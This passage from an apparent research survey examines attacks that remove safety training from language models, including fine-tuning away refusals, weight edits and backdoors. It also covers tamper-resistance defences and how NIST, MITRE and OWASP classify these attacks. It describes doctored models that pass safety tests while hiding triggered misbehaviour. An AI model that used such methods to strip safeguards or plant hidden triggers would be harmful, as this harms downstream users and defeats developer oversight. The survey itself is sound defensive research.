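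O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer can find and remove precise scientific knowledge because it comes from a small part of the training data, whereas complying with a harmful request, or being rude, takes no special knowledge. A model that has learned to answer questions in general can answer harmful ones too, and it did not learn to comply from a separate set of documents that could be removed. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits the evidence that fine-tuning on ten examples could be enough to restore compliance.

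It also means that filtering offers little protection against fraud, harassment or other harms that need only common knowledge. Filtering is also difficult in cybersecurity, because attackers need much of the same knowledge as defenders.

A filtered model can also use information that somebody gives it. Circuit breaking made models worse at using dangerous passages placed in the prompt, but no defence that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood fine-tuning combined with such a passage. They note that the model may add little, since a person able to find the passage could also read it unaided. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, and Casper and colleagues leave open whether a model lacking knowledge of a subject would find and use the right sources as well as one that has it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) counts filtering among the most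 durable defences, but for reasons like these recommends combining it with others.

### What the attacker pays

Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The longest attacks by O'Brien and colleagues ran for about 10,000 steps and took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, which would cost about $100 if each processor rented for $3 an hour. As O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge, anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands. A defence that makes an attack a hundred times as long may therefore add very little to its price.

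The training data could be a bigger expense. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they are fairly harmless stand-ins. Material that taught someone to make a weapon would need rarer expertise. Attackers would face this expense mainly when teaching a model knowledge it lacks, because examples of compliance are cheap to write. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether the need for data would hold attackers back, and nobody has measured how good the data must be.

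Wallace and colleagues fixed a large budget and asked how much harm an attacker could do with it, rather than looking for the lowest cost of success. They assumed a skilled attacker who had millions of dollars' worth of computing time but could not train a comparable model from scratch. Using OpenAI's own training methods, they reduced gpt-oss's refusals to nearly zero and tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The modified model was still weaker overall than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time. OpenAI took this into account when it decided to release gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

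### Keeping part of the model closed

A developer could also let users fine-tune most of a released model's weights while keeping a small component that matters for safety frozen, encrypted or otherwise locked. *Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calls this a partly protected open-weight release.

Their component is a gate that lets text through in the usual way but blocks gradients from harmful training examples. If $h$ is the list of activations for one token, written as a row, the gate's main layer computes

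$$O(h) = (h W h^\top)\, h$$

where $W$ is a fixed, symmetric table. The developer chooses $W$ so that $hW$ is close to zero for the activations that harmful examples produce. Every term in the gradient passing back through this layer contains $hW$, so the gradient nearly vanishes too.

Suppose the only non-zero entry of a two-by-two $W$ is a 1 in the bottom right corner. For a harmful example with $h = (1, 0)$, $hW$ is $(0, 0)$, and no gradient passes through. For a harmless example with $h = (0.6, 0.8)$, $hW$ is $(0, 0.8)$, and training proceeds. In practice the developer sets a threshold for how close to zero $hW$ must be for an example to count as harmful. A second layer, the inverse adapter, undoes the distortion so that the model's answers stay almost the same.

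In six combinations of models and datasets, fine-tuning on harmful examples left the rate of harmful answers close to its earlier level. On one of the datasets, the gate could block harmful examples only by also blocking more of the harmless ones.

These results depend on a narrow threat model. Huang and colleagues exclude any attacker who deletes, bypasses, replaces or retrains the protected component, on the grounds that this would require far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. They consider only fine-tuning on example answers, with about 100 harmful examples and a single graphics processor. But the inverse adapter is there to cancel the effect of the main layer, so a model without either should work about as well as before. Nearly all the security must therefore come from whatever prevents their removal, but the experiments tested only fine-tuning with both in place. The threat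 model also excludes edits that use no gradients, such as those that defeated other defences in Kuo and colleagues' tests.

If the lock did hold, the user would have less than a person with downloaded weights normally has. Casper and colleagues discuss similar arrangements, mainly as temporary stages before a full release. A developer can keep some layers on its own servers, but then the two parts of the model must communicate for every token, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. The developer can instead tie the model to approved hardware, which few users have, or encrypt the weights so that the model runs without anyone seeing them, which is currently practical only for models with tens of millions of weights. In all three cases, the developer regains some of the control that the trusted-learner assumption gave to the defender.

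### Cost and classification

Research on tamper resistance gives a reason to treat the modification of released weights as a problem in adversarial machine learning. The developer's training choices affect how much work an attacker must do, and the attacker adapts to those choices, much as in the Berkeley group's analysis of the moving detector.

Qi and colleagues compare the problems in this research with those in the study of adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool a trained classifier, where published defences have repeatedly failed after slight changes to the attack. They recommend remedies from that field, such as designing attacks for each defence and reporting the worst result as well as the average.

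Resistance to modification is a matter of machine learning because the effort needed to overcome it depends on what the model learned and how. Being able to measure that effort is not enough, since the effort of breaking into a safe can be measured too. Glarou and Jaggi changed pretraining so that modification took twenty times as much effort as it did with filtering, without any lock or legal restriction. The argument is therefore strongest for knowledge that a developer has kept out of the weights. It is weaker for ordinary refusals, which take so little effort to remove that the developer's choices have hardly made a difference.

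## How NIST, MITRE and OWASP classify these attacks

Researchers disagree about what kind of attack removing safety training is, but security teams still need names for attacks, and three organisations publish catalogues that supply them. NIST's taxonomy defines terms for the whole field of adversarial machine learning. MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, records the steps attackers take against AI systems. OWASP, a foundation that publishes free guidance on software security, lists ten main risks to applications built on language models. All three cover models whose safeguards somebody has removed, but they differ on who the attacker and the victim are.

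### NIST's edition of January 2024

The first experiments on fine-tuning away a chatbot's refusals were only a few months old when Vassilev and colleagues published their January 2024 edition. They kept integrity, availability and privacy as attacker goals, much as the Berkeley group had defined them, and added a fourth for generative AI, the abuse violation, in which an attacker repurposes a system for their own ends, such as producing hate speech or malicious code.

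The category was broad enough to include both people who persuade a chatbot to break its rules and outsiders who hide instructions in a web page so that someone else's chatbot recommends a fraudulent site. In one demonstration, researchers got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize.

The early NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues listed four attacker capabilities against generative AI: controlling a subset of the training data, sending queries, controlling source code, and controlling outside resources that the model reads while it runs. It did not include changing the model's weights in that list, though it listed "model control" as a capability against predictive AI, which includes classifiers such as spam filters.

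Vassilev and colleagues discussed the removal of safety training in their closing chapter on open problems. They warned that companies often fine-tune a chatbot for their own purposes and may weaken its safety training by doing so, citing the 2023 experiments by Qi's team. They also cited *Shadow Alignment* to show how easily people can subvert open models, and asked whether society should allow such models at all. As precedents, they compared strong cryptography, which is public even though criminals can use it, with uncontrolled genetic engineering, which society has judged too risky for open access. They wanted the question settled before models became so powerful that the answer no longer mattered.

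The remaining passage cites *Shadow Alignment* again, in a warning about trojans, which are hidden changes that make a model misbehave when a trigger appears. The citation fits poorly because Yang and colleagues trained their models to answer forbidden questions in general, with no trigger. A trojan also harms users who are unaware of it, whereas a person who removes a model's refusals usually intends to use the result. In early 2024 the taxonomy had no term for such a person, which may be why it grouped the paper with trojans.

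### What changed in March 2025

The next edition has two additional authors, one from the US AI Safety Institute and one from the UK AI Security Institute, and it deals with misuse much more directly. Vassilev and colleagues made these changes:

| | January 2024 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth attacker goal for generative AI | Abuse: repurposing a system for the attacker's own ends | Misuse enablement: getting round technical restrictions that the system's owner placed on its use |
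| Capabilities against generative AI | Training data, queries, outside resources, source code | Training data, queries, outside resources, model |
| Training data control, in the main text | A subset of the data | A subset of the data |
| Training data control, in the glossary | A part of the data | Some or all of the data |
| Fine-tuning away refusals | A topic in the closing discussion | A named attack, "fine-tuning circumvention" |
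| Open weights | A dilemma for society | One way for an attacker to gain model control |

Misuse enablement replaced abuse. The newer definition depends on what a person did to a model's safeguards, which is easier to observe than the person's purpose. If a fraudster asks a base model, which has never had safety training, to write a deceptive email, this looks like abuse under the older definition, but it isn't misuse enablement because there is no restriction to get round. A novelist who removes a model's refusals to write violent scenes has got round a restriction, so the newer definition applies whether or not anybody is harmed.

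Vassilev and colleagues also give a reason for including misuse in a taxonomy of machine learning attacks. Developers forbid different things, but the same techniques often defeat their safeguards whatever the subject. A taxonomy can therefore classify the techniques without taking a position on which uses are harmful. Yang and colleagues' results support this, since their models learned to comply with forbidden requests even in categories absent from the training examples.

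The definition is less clear about who counts as the system's owner. A company that runs a fine-tuning service plainly owns the system and sets its restrictions. When a model is downloaded, the developer has trained the refusals into the weights, but somebody else runs the copy and decides how to use it. Vassilev and colleagues evidently mean to include this case, because one of the three papers they cite for fine-tuning circumvention describes removing the safety training from a Llama 2 model, whose weights anyone could download. They don't explain why the developer's restrictions should count as the owner's after the download.

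The document mentions fine-tuning circumvention only in a diagram, one sentence on model control and a one-line glossary entry. NIST gives most classes of attack an identifier, so that other documents can refer to them, and lists the identifiers in an index. The index lists only one attack under misuse, prompt injection. Fine-tuning circumvention has no identifier and no section of its own, and therefore no list of defences.

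The name is also too narrow. The glossary defines the attack as fine-tuning a model to remove refusals or other safeguards inside it. A person can get the same result without fine-tuning by directly calculating new weights with the refusal direction removed. The taxonomy covers this attacker's capability, model control, and goal, misuse enablement, but has no name for the method.

Under the glossary's new wording, somebody who supplies a whole fine-tuning set has training data control, but the glossary still defines data poisoning as an attack by somebody who controls *part* of the training data. Read literally, that definition covers an attacker who replaces nine tenths of a dataset but not one who replaces all of it. Vassilev and colleagues probably didn't intend this. The definitions come from a time when an attacker who controlled the entire dataset seemed unrealistic, and the revision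 updated only one of them.

The taxonomy also leaves unclear when the attack happens. It divides attacks on generative AI into those at training time and those on a deployed model, and counts fine-tuning as part of training. But the developer finished training before release, and the attacker has restarted it. The passages describing the two stages do not place fine-tuning circumvention in either. The taxonomy states only, in an earlier passage, that attackers can later target safety training to "recover or re-enable" harmful abilities.

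Accidents are easier to classify because the taxonomy excludes failures without an adversary, such as those caused by design flaws. The 2023 paper by Qi's team covered both accidental and deliberate loss of safety. NIST cited it in 2024 for the risk of ordinary customisation and in 2025 as an example of fine-tuning circumvention.

### One capability for services and open weights

In the 2025 edition, an attacker has model control if they can modify a model's weights, whether through a public fine-tuning service or because the weights are open. There is a case for using one term for both routes, because they have the same effect. In 2023, researchers removed safety training by both.

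But the term leaves out most of what a defender wants to know. A customer of an ordinary fine-tuning service mainly influences the training data, whereas someone who has downloaded the weights takes over the choice of $H$, which the Berkeley group's game assigns to the defender.

The difference affects which defences are available. For attacks through prompts, Vassilev and colleagues organise defences around the life of a model that a developer hosts for many users. These defences include safety training, tests before release, filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring, and bans on malicious users. A fine-tuning provider can use all of them. A developer who has published the weights can use only those applied before publication, such as removing dangerous material from the training data. Society can also prepare for misuse, for instance by using AI to find and repair software flaws before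 attackers exploit them. Knowing that an attacker has model control doesn't tell a defender which of these defences are available.

NIST also classifies attackers by knowledge, from white-box attackers, who know everything about the system, to black-box attackers, who know little or nothing. This partly separates downloaders from customers who fine-tune a closed model. A downloader can inspect the weights and so is close to the white-box end, while the customer is closer to the black-box end. But an attacker can know a model's weights without controlling the model. For example, Microsoft's service has offered fine-tuning of Llama 3.3 70B, whose original weights are public. A customer can study those weights in full but has no power over how Microsoft trains the new version or whether it keeps running.

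NIST already has a better term in source code control, a capability it lists for attacks on predictive AI. It means the ability to modify the code of the learning algorithm, which is close to choosing $H$. If the taxonomy applied the term to fine-tuning, a customer of an ordinary service would have limited model control without source code control. Someone who downloads the weights would have both, as would a customer of Tinker, who writes the training loop.

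The 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy drops source code control from its list of attacker capabilities for generative AI, probably because Vassilev and colleagues had used the term in 2024 largely for malicious programs hidden in model files, which run when somebody opens the file. The newer edition has no section on that problem and concentrates on attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning. Removing the entry made sense for malicious files, but it also removed the closest available description of somebody who controls the training algorithm.

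Attackers can also use access to training or weights for purposes other than removing refusals. Vassilev and colleagues mention an attack that used a fine-tuning interface to extract personal information from a model's pretraining data, which is a privacy violation. Someone with open weights can also use them to compute a string of text that makes the open model comply, and the same string sometimes works on a closed model. This is an exploratory attack in the sense of the early taxonomies, because the closed model's weights never change.

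### MITRE: the altered model as equipment

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, describes how an attack unfolds. It has the same structure as ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of ordinary computer intrusions. A tactic is an attacker's goal at a certain stage, such as getting into a network or stealing data, and a technique is a way of achieving it. Release 2026.07 has 16 tactics, of which 14 have a counterpart in ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access, which covers ways of gaining access to a model, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparing an attack on a particular model.

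ATLAS defines its tactics for an organisation that has systems to defend. Under the tactic Impact, for instance, attackers manipulate, interrupt or destroy "your AI systems and data". A person who removes the refusals from a downloaded model at home does nothing to any organisation's systems. But the altered model can still be useful in an attack on somebody, so ATLAS classifies it under Resource Development, the tactic that covers attackers creating, buying or stealing things they will need later. Within that tactic, the technique Obtain Capabilities: Generative AI (AML.T0016.002) includes models with their safeguards removed.

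That entry dates from March 2025, the month of NIST's new edition. Earlier releases had a technique for acquiring public models, which MITRE created in 2021, but its purpose was different. The attacker downloads the model the victim uses, or a similar one, and studies it to tailor an attack on the victim's model. The Berkeley group imagined an attacker using a copy of a spam filter in the same way. Since 2025 the catalogue has also covered attackers who obtain a generative model for what it can produce.

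MITRE also lists fine-tuning under Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000), as one way to change a model's weights. In this technique, the altered model belongs to the target or will reach it. MITRE describes poisoning the target model as a form of attack staging, and includes manipulated models among the things an intruder may leave behind to keep access.

A criminal might fine-tune a downloaded model until it stops refusing, then have it write convincing emails to a company's staff. If an employee gives away a password, the criminal could use it to reach the company's own chatbot and fine-tune that model to mislead customers. The two training runs could use the same code, but ATLAS classifies the first as Resource Development and the second as poisoning. They differ in when they happen in the attack and whose model they change.

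ATLAS also covers stolen weights, which NIST mostly leaves to ordinary cybersecurity. Its Exfiltration tactic includes the theft of AI artifacts, either for their commercial value or for use in later operations, and MITRE names model repositories among the common places to look for them. A thief who then removes the stolen model's refusals is preparing equipment, as is someone who does the same to a downloaded model. Defenders' chance to intervene is during the theft, because attackers can alter a private copy offline. MITRE notes that some staging techniques are hard to counter for the same reason.

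### OWASP: the danger to whoever downloads the model

OWASP's 2025 list is for people who build applications on language models. Its third entry, *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, covers components that these builders get from others. In one scenario, an attacker fine-tunes a popular open model to remove important safety features and perform well on insurance tasks. The attacker also trains the model to score highly on safety tests while keeping narrow triggers for bad behaviour, then publishes it on Hugging Face, where victims download it because they trust the scores.

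Removing safety features is only one step in this attack. The harm depends on deception, since the victims would not have wanted the model had they known. Most of the thousands of altered models that 10a Labs counted don't involve this deception, because their makers removed the safety training openly and many users choose them for that reason. Two identical files could therefore belong in different classes if one is advertised as uncensored and the other is presented as a safe insurance assistant, since only the second deceives the people who download it.

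OWASP covers more ways of altering a model than NIST's "fine-tuning circumvention" does. It includes direct changes to the weights, as in PoisonGPT, a model that its makers altered to spread misinformation and then published on Hugging Face. It also warns that a malicious LoRA adapter can compromise a base model that was sound when tested.

The recommended defences for someone obtaining a model are to use trustworthy suppliers, keep an inventory of components, check signatures and file hashes, and test the model for its intended use. A hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from a file, can expose a fake copy of a well-known model because it won't match the original's hash. It doesn't help in the insurance scenario, where the attacker published the original and the hash would therefore match. Testing is a better defence there, although OWASP cautions that attackers can train a model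 to pass published benchmarks. None of these measures affects someone who removes a model's refusals for their own use, since that person already knows what is in the file.

The entry's reading list includes the study by Zhan and colleagues, who removed GPT-4's safeguards through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The result is relevant to the insurance scenario, but the study is an odd inclusion because nobody in the experiment downloaded a doctored model, so it is not an example of a supply chain attack.

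The next entry on the 2025 list, data and model poisoning, covers tampering with data for pretraining, fine-tuning or embedding (turning text into numbers for search) to introduce weaknesses, hidden triggers or bias. According to trade reports, OWASP's list of August 2026 moves attacks that subvert models by fine-tuning into this category. That would bring these attacks closer to the causative attacks of the old taxonomy, but they would still matter to OWASP's readers mainly when the altered model ends up in their application.

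### Three cases in three schemes

The table shows where three cases fall in each scheme. In the first two, the same person removes the refusals and uses the model. Some placements are based on the schemes' definitions because the documents don't discuss the exact case.

| Case | NIST, March 2025 | MITRE ATLAS, 2026.07 | OWASP, 2025 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody removes the refusals from a downloaded model and keeps it private | Model control, with the goal of misuse enablement; "fine-tuning circumvention" if the method is fine-tuning | Resource Development, under Obtain Capabilities: Generative AI | No clear place, since no application is at risk |
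| A customer removes a model's refusals through a fine-tuning service | The same capability, goal and attack | Resource Development, if the customer wants the model for a later attack | No clear place; data and model poisoning if an outsider tampered with the customer's file |
| Somebody publishes a doctored model for unsuspecting users | Model poisoning, as a supply chain attack | Poison AI Model | Supply chain |

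NIST, MITRE and OWASP agree most closely on how to classify a doctored model. It involves an attacker, a deceived user and a system that behaves worse than the user expects, so it resembles attacks already in their catalogues. They agree much less on how to classify the private removal of a model's safeguards, because their catalogues have different purposes.

Vassilev and colleagues want a common vocabulary, so they classify attacks by the attacker's goal and capabilities, without first identifying a victim. Their classification can therefore include someone who downloads a model and alters it alone, but applying the label doesn't establish whether the altered model ever hurt anyone.

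MITRE records what attackers do on the way to a target, so an attacker's private model matters because of what the attacker may do next. The useful defence may have nothing to do with the model. A company that expects more convincing fraudulent emails can train its staff and protect its passwords, but it cannot make the criminal's copy of the model refuse requests again.

OWASP lists risks to applications to help builders protect them. An insurance company choosing a model needs to know whether somebody has tampered with it, and gains little from knowing that other people run altered models on their own computers. A developer deciding whether to publish weights does need to know about those altered models, but OWASP's list was not designed to inform that decision.

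None of the three schemes fits attacks through a fine-tuning service well. NIST uses one term for both these services and open weights, which obscures the provider's ability to intervene. Under MITRE's scheme, the provider may count only as a supplier of the attacker's equipment, even though its own computers train the model and produce the answers. OWASP would normally treat the customer as the builder who needs protection, but here the customer is the attacker. A provider would need to take the attacker's goal from NIST, the likely next steps from MITRE and the checks on outside data from OWASP, then add the defences that are possible only because it runs the training.

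## Causative attack or new category

A catalogue can give an attack a useful name without settling whether removing a model's refusals is a new kind of attack or an old kind carried out by a more powerful attacker. Research papers mostly use the term "harmful fine-tuning attack", and many classify it as a form of data poisoning, which would make it causative in the Berkeley group's terms.

### The case for "causative"

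Fine-tuning away refusals can be classified on all three of the Berkeley group's axes. Its influence is causative because the attacker changes the model by choosing its training examples. A chat model that refuses only some requests sorts them much as a spam filter sorts mail, so an answer to a harmful request is a false negative and therefore an integrity violation. The attack is near the indiscriminate end of the specificity axis because the attacker usually wants answers to harmful requests of every kind. Under this classification, the victim is the developer, whose intended policy the model no longer follows.

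A customer who uploads a file to a fine-tuning service fits the causative category best. In *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) describe this customer with a single number, $p$, the harmful share of the uploaded examples. (This Huang is not the first author of the 2011 taxonomy.) In their threat model, the customer controls only the data, and the provider runs the training and may filter the file. Real services also let customers choose a few settings, but otherwise this is the familiar poisoning attack, with $p$ as the contamination fraction. In experiments with a small Llama 2 model and 1,000 examples of a film-review task, a higher $p$ produced more harmful answers but hardly changed accuracy on the reviews. That combination helps the attacker, because damage that leaves ordinary performance intact is hard to notice.

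Huang and colleagues also compare the two attacks directly. In both, harmful examples are mixed with ordinary ones, and the defender cannot easily separate them. Both teach the model to produce a certain kind of output in response to a certain kind of input, which is a secret trigger for a backdoor and any harmful request for harmful fine-tuning. Poisoning can serve many purposes, whereas harmful fine-tuning always aims to break safety training. These differences concern the attacker's aims, which the old taxonomy covers on its other two axes, so they don't count against the causative label.

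Li and colleagues warn that researchers do not agree on what a fine-tuning attack is. Some mean only backdoors, while others mean a general loss of safety that needs no trigger. Li and colleagues' own definition covers an attacker who manipulates the dataset, the weight changes, an adapter or the training interface, so that the updated model departs from its expected safety boundaries. This is broader than the Berkeley group's "causative" because it can include an attacker who supplies no data.

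### Contamination, deception and missing data

An attacker can contaminate only data that was clean to begin with. If a tenth of a customer's fine-tuning file is harmful, the provider can regard the rest as clean, but a file that is harmful throughout contains no clean data. The comparison with hidden poisoned data also holds only from the provider's side, because the customer who wrote the file knows which examples are harmful. When someone fine-tunes a downloaded model, there is no provider from whom the examples could be hidden.

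The Berkeley group set no upper limit on the attacker's share, and $p$ can equal 1, which supporters of the causative label can cite in its defense. But Huang and colleagues also let $p$ equal 0, treating harmless fine-tuning as a special case of their threat model, and they call customers who upload harmful examples by mistake "unintentional attackers". A class that includes both accidents and complete control of the data describes an effect on safety more than an attack.

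A second objection is that someone who removes a model's refusals for private use deceives nobody, whereas the users of a poisoned spam filter rely on it without knowing it was poisoned. Huang and colleagues raise this objection as a personal opinion, to explain why they study services rather than downloaded weights. They ask why anyone would attack their own model, and why a company should worry about a model that somebody else trained and deployed.

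One proposed motive for attacking a fine-tuning service is to get the provider into legal trouble. A customer might damage a model on purpose, because the harmful answers would come from the provider's own servers. The provider would then be a victim in the old sense, deceived about the model it was running. This could happen, but the popularity of openly uncensored models suggests that most people who remove refusals want the answers. The survey's appendix extends the same motive to open weights, on the grounds that a publisher who failed to filter the pretraining data is partly liable for what the model says. That case is weaker because the publisher neither trains nor runs the altered copy.

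One could also reply that the definition of a causative attack doesn't mention deception. Forcing open a safe to steal from it is burglary even though nobody is deceived. But the burglar takes something from the safe's owner, and it is hard to say what a developer loses when somebody alters a private copy of the model.

The last objection is that some methods, such as editing out the refusal direction, use no training data and so fall outside the definition. They count as causative only if the term covers any influence on how the model came to have its present weights. The influence axis would then separate attackers who change the model from those who change only its inputs. This departs from the Berkeley group's wording, but other researchers had been moving toward this broader reading for years before anyone used fine-tuning to remove a chatbot's refusals.

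### Attackers who already controlled training

In their computer security review *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) listed three ways an attacker can interfere with training: adding examples, altering existing ones, or tampering with the learning algorithm itself, which they called logic corruption. They described logic corruption as very powerful and difficult to defend against, but reviewed only attacks on data, explaining that an attacker without limits could obviously make the learner learn anything, "leading to complete unavailability of the system". This assumes that somebody else wants to use the system, whereas complete control makes a private copy more useful to the person altering it.

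A year later, *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) studied such an attacker in detail. In its scenario, a user who cannot afford to train a neural network pays somebody else to do it. The user sends the training data and the network's design, and receives the finished weights $\Theta'$. The trainer may add examples, change the learning algorithm's settings or write the weights by hand. Gu and colleagues contrasted this with earlier work, including work in the field the 2011 taxonomy covered, in which the attacker influenced a fixed share of the data and could not change the algorithm. They thought the older assumption was reasonable for models that were cheap to train, because few people would have outsourced the training.

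The trainer is still not free to do anything, because the user accepts the weights only if

$$\text{accuracy}(\Theta', D_{\text{valid}}) \ge a^*$$

where $D_{\text{valid}}$ is test data that the trainer has not seen and $a^*$ is the accuracy the user requires. The inspection takes over the role that the contamination fraction played for the spammer. A backdoor can pass it. One of their networks read stop signs as speed-limit signs when a particular sticker was attached, yet lost less than 1% of its accuracy on ordinary images. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of poisoning, point out that an attack meant to ruin accuracy in general would be pointless here, since the user would reject the model.

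Federated learning let other attackers control part of the training. In federated learning, many devices, such as phones, train one shared model without handing over their data. In each round, a server sends out the current model, some of the devices train it on their own data, and the server averages the changes they send back. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) described an attacker who has taken over a few devices. The attacker chooses those devices' data, their training procedure and the changes they send back, but cannot alter the averaging or the other devices.

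Suppose ten devices train a shared model by averaging their updates, and an attacker who controls one device wants to raise a weight from 0.50 to 0.80. If the other nine devices hardly change the weight, an update of 0.30 from the attacker raises it by only 0.03, while an update of 3.00 raises it by the full 0.30. Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) enlarged a single attacker's update in this way in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*. The shared model learned to label a chosen picture of a sandal as a sneaker and still became accurate on other pictures. The attack failed when the attacker trained on mislabelled pictures without enlarging the update, even when there were about as many mislabelled pictures as pictures in a device's own data.

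An attacker who follows the prescribed algorithm can send only the updates that some dataset would produce, whereas one who writes the update directly can send any numbers. Bhagoji and colleagues therefore held that model poisoning, as both groups called it, includes poisoning with mislabelled data as a special case. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that model poisoning needed only eight compromised participants to make a backdoor work half the time, compared with 400 for data poisoning. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) later questioned how much such attacks achieve in real federated systems with simple defences, though it concentrated on attacks that lower overall accuracy.

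As the threat grew, the term "poisoning" widened to cover more than changes to training data. Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced model poisoning as a new class of poisoning. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) likewise called it a poisoning strategy in which the attacker need not alter data or labels, and *A Survey on Federated Learning Poisoning Attacks and Defenses* (2023) used "poisoning" for attacks on both data and weights. Cinà and colleagues focused on training data but also included attackers who gain some control over the learning process. This history gives some support to calling a direct edit to the weights causative.

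In each of these cases, though, someone other than the attacker trusts the model. The owner of the outsourced network installs it in a car, and the people whose phones trained the shared model use its suggestions. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) changed about 0.0002% of the weights of Microsoft's Phi-2, some 5,600 of 2.8 billion, so that a trigger made the model produce a fixed output. The altered model's first choice of next token matched the original's throughout eight test prompts. Here too the threat is to someone else, a developer who downloads the file believing it to be sound. The precedents therefore support calling control over the algorithm or the weights causative, but in none of them is the attacker the only user.

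### Model tampering as a category

The rival proposal classifies attacks by what the attacker changes. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) defines model tampering attacks as those that modify a model's weights or internal activations, in contrast to input-space attacks, which work only through the prompt. Tampering covers fine-tuning, pruning and disturbances to the activations, so it includes an attacker without data, whom "causative" includes only under a special reading.

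Che and colleagues tested whether the two groups of attacks behave differently. They used eight methods to suppress knowledge of hazardous biology in Llama 3 8B, saving eight versions of the model as each method progressed. They tried five prompt attacks and six forms of tampering on these 64 models and one released by other researchers, and measured how much each attack raised a model's score on WMDP-Bio, where guessing gives 25%. The table shows the best version for some of the methods, with the worst result from each group of attacks. The last column gives results on a test of written conversation.

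| Method | WMDP-Bio before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | Conversation score, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| ELM (imitates a model without the knowledge) | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Circuit breaking looked almost perfect against prompt attacks but failed against tampering. TAR resisted tampering better, but the model it produced could barely hold a conversation. Fine-tuning was the most effective kind of tampering. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. A single training step on biology text without the hazardous material raised the score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. The paper gives 16 steps as the limit for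 all its fine-tuning, but its appendix lists some runs of up to 50.

They also asked whether tampering could reveal weaknesses to prompts that nobody had tried. The UK AI Security Institute supplied a prompt attack that most of the researchers could not see. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models, so fine-tuning a model gives its developer a fairly cautious estimate of what an unknown prompt might extract. Predicting which models were more vulnerable than others was harder. Pruning and harmless fine-tuning correlated with the success of the secret attack, but the other correlations were weak. On a different biology test from the same institute, tampering results had little predictive value once the researchers allowed for the models' ordinary WMDP scores.

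Some of the evidence favours putting the attacks in a common category. In a principal component analysis of the attacks' success, three patterns accounted for 89% of the variation between models, which Che and colleagues take to mean that different attacks exploit related mechanisms. But the attacks' results may agree partly because every attack has little to recover from a model that has lost little of its knowledge, and because the 65 models were mostly successive versions from the same eight training runs. The researchers reduced this problem by giving less weight to models in which the suppression had worked badly.

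Other results in the same paper support the opposite conclusion. The success rates of the prompt attacks correlated strongly with one another, at 0.78 to 0.97, while those of the tampering attacks correlated more weakly, both with the prompt attacks and with one another, which the appendix attributes to different mechanisms. Adding tampering results to a statistical model that already used prompt attacks improved its prediction of a model's worst case, raising the measure of fit from 0.77 to 0.83 in one comparison, but did not consistently improve its predictions of the average case.

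The attacks also did not divide neatly into prompt attacks and tampering. Pruning and harmless fine-tuning behaved much like two kinds of prompt attack, and the two harmful fine-tuning methods differed from each other more than some prompt attacks differed from disturbances to the activations. A taxonomy that sorted attacks by which models they succeed on would therefore not have tampering as a class.

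There is less evidence for refusals. Che and colleagues tested nine versions of Llama 3 8B and found no clear correlation between tampering and the five prompt attacks. Tampering correlated well with Cascade, a commercial attack that persuades a model over several turns of conversation. Nine models are too few for firm conclusions, and every model in the study was derived from the same original.

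The experiments give a good reason to test tampering separately, because it reached knowledge that prompts could not, but they do not establish that it is a separate kind of attack. The correlations describe the weakness being exploited, whereas the influence axis was meant to describe the attacker's powers, and two attackers with very different powers can exploit the same weakness.

The category is also hard to define. Every causative attack, including the spammer's, changes a model's weights, so "modifying the weights" must mean something more direct. But a customer of a fine-tuning service also changes weights only through someone else's training run, and Che and colleagues count models with fine-tuning services among those exposed to tampering. A strict definition would exclude this customer, but one loose enough to include them would also include the spammer.

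### Who chooses, and who is harmed

Both answers look simpler in general than in specific cases. The table shows the attacker's control over each part of the process in six cases, and who is harmed in each.

| Case | Training data | Algorithm | Weights | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned spam filter | Attacker adds a share | Defender | Defender's learner produces them | People who use the filter |
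| Outsourced training | User supplies it, attacker can change it | Attacker, within the user's network design | Attacker | The user who accepts the model, and anyone relying on it |
| Federated model poisoning | Attacker for a few devices | Attacker for those devices, server for the averaging | Attacker writes some of the updates | People who use the shared model |
| Fine-tuning service | Customer, subject to the provider's filter and additions | Provider | Provider's learner produces them | Targets of misuse, and possibly the provider |
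| Fine-tuning of downloaded weights | The person with the copy | The same person | The same person | Targets of misuse, if there are any |
| Direct edit of downloaded weights | None needed | The same person chooses the calculation | The same person | Targets of misuse, if there are any |

"Causative" in the narrow sense fits the first case and, less well, the fourth, because in both the attacker can influence the model only through a learner that somebody else runs. "Tampering" fits the second, fifth and sixth cases, where the attacker can write the weights. But it groups the dishonest trainer of a road-sign detector with somebody who edits a chatbot at home, even though only the trainer has a customer to deceive.

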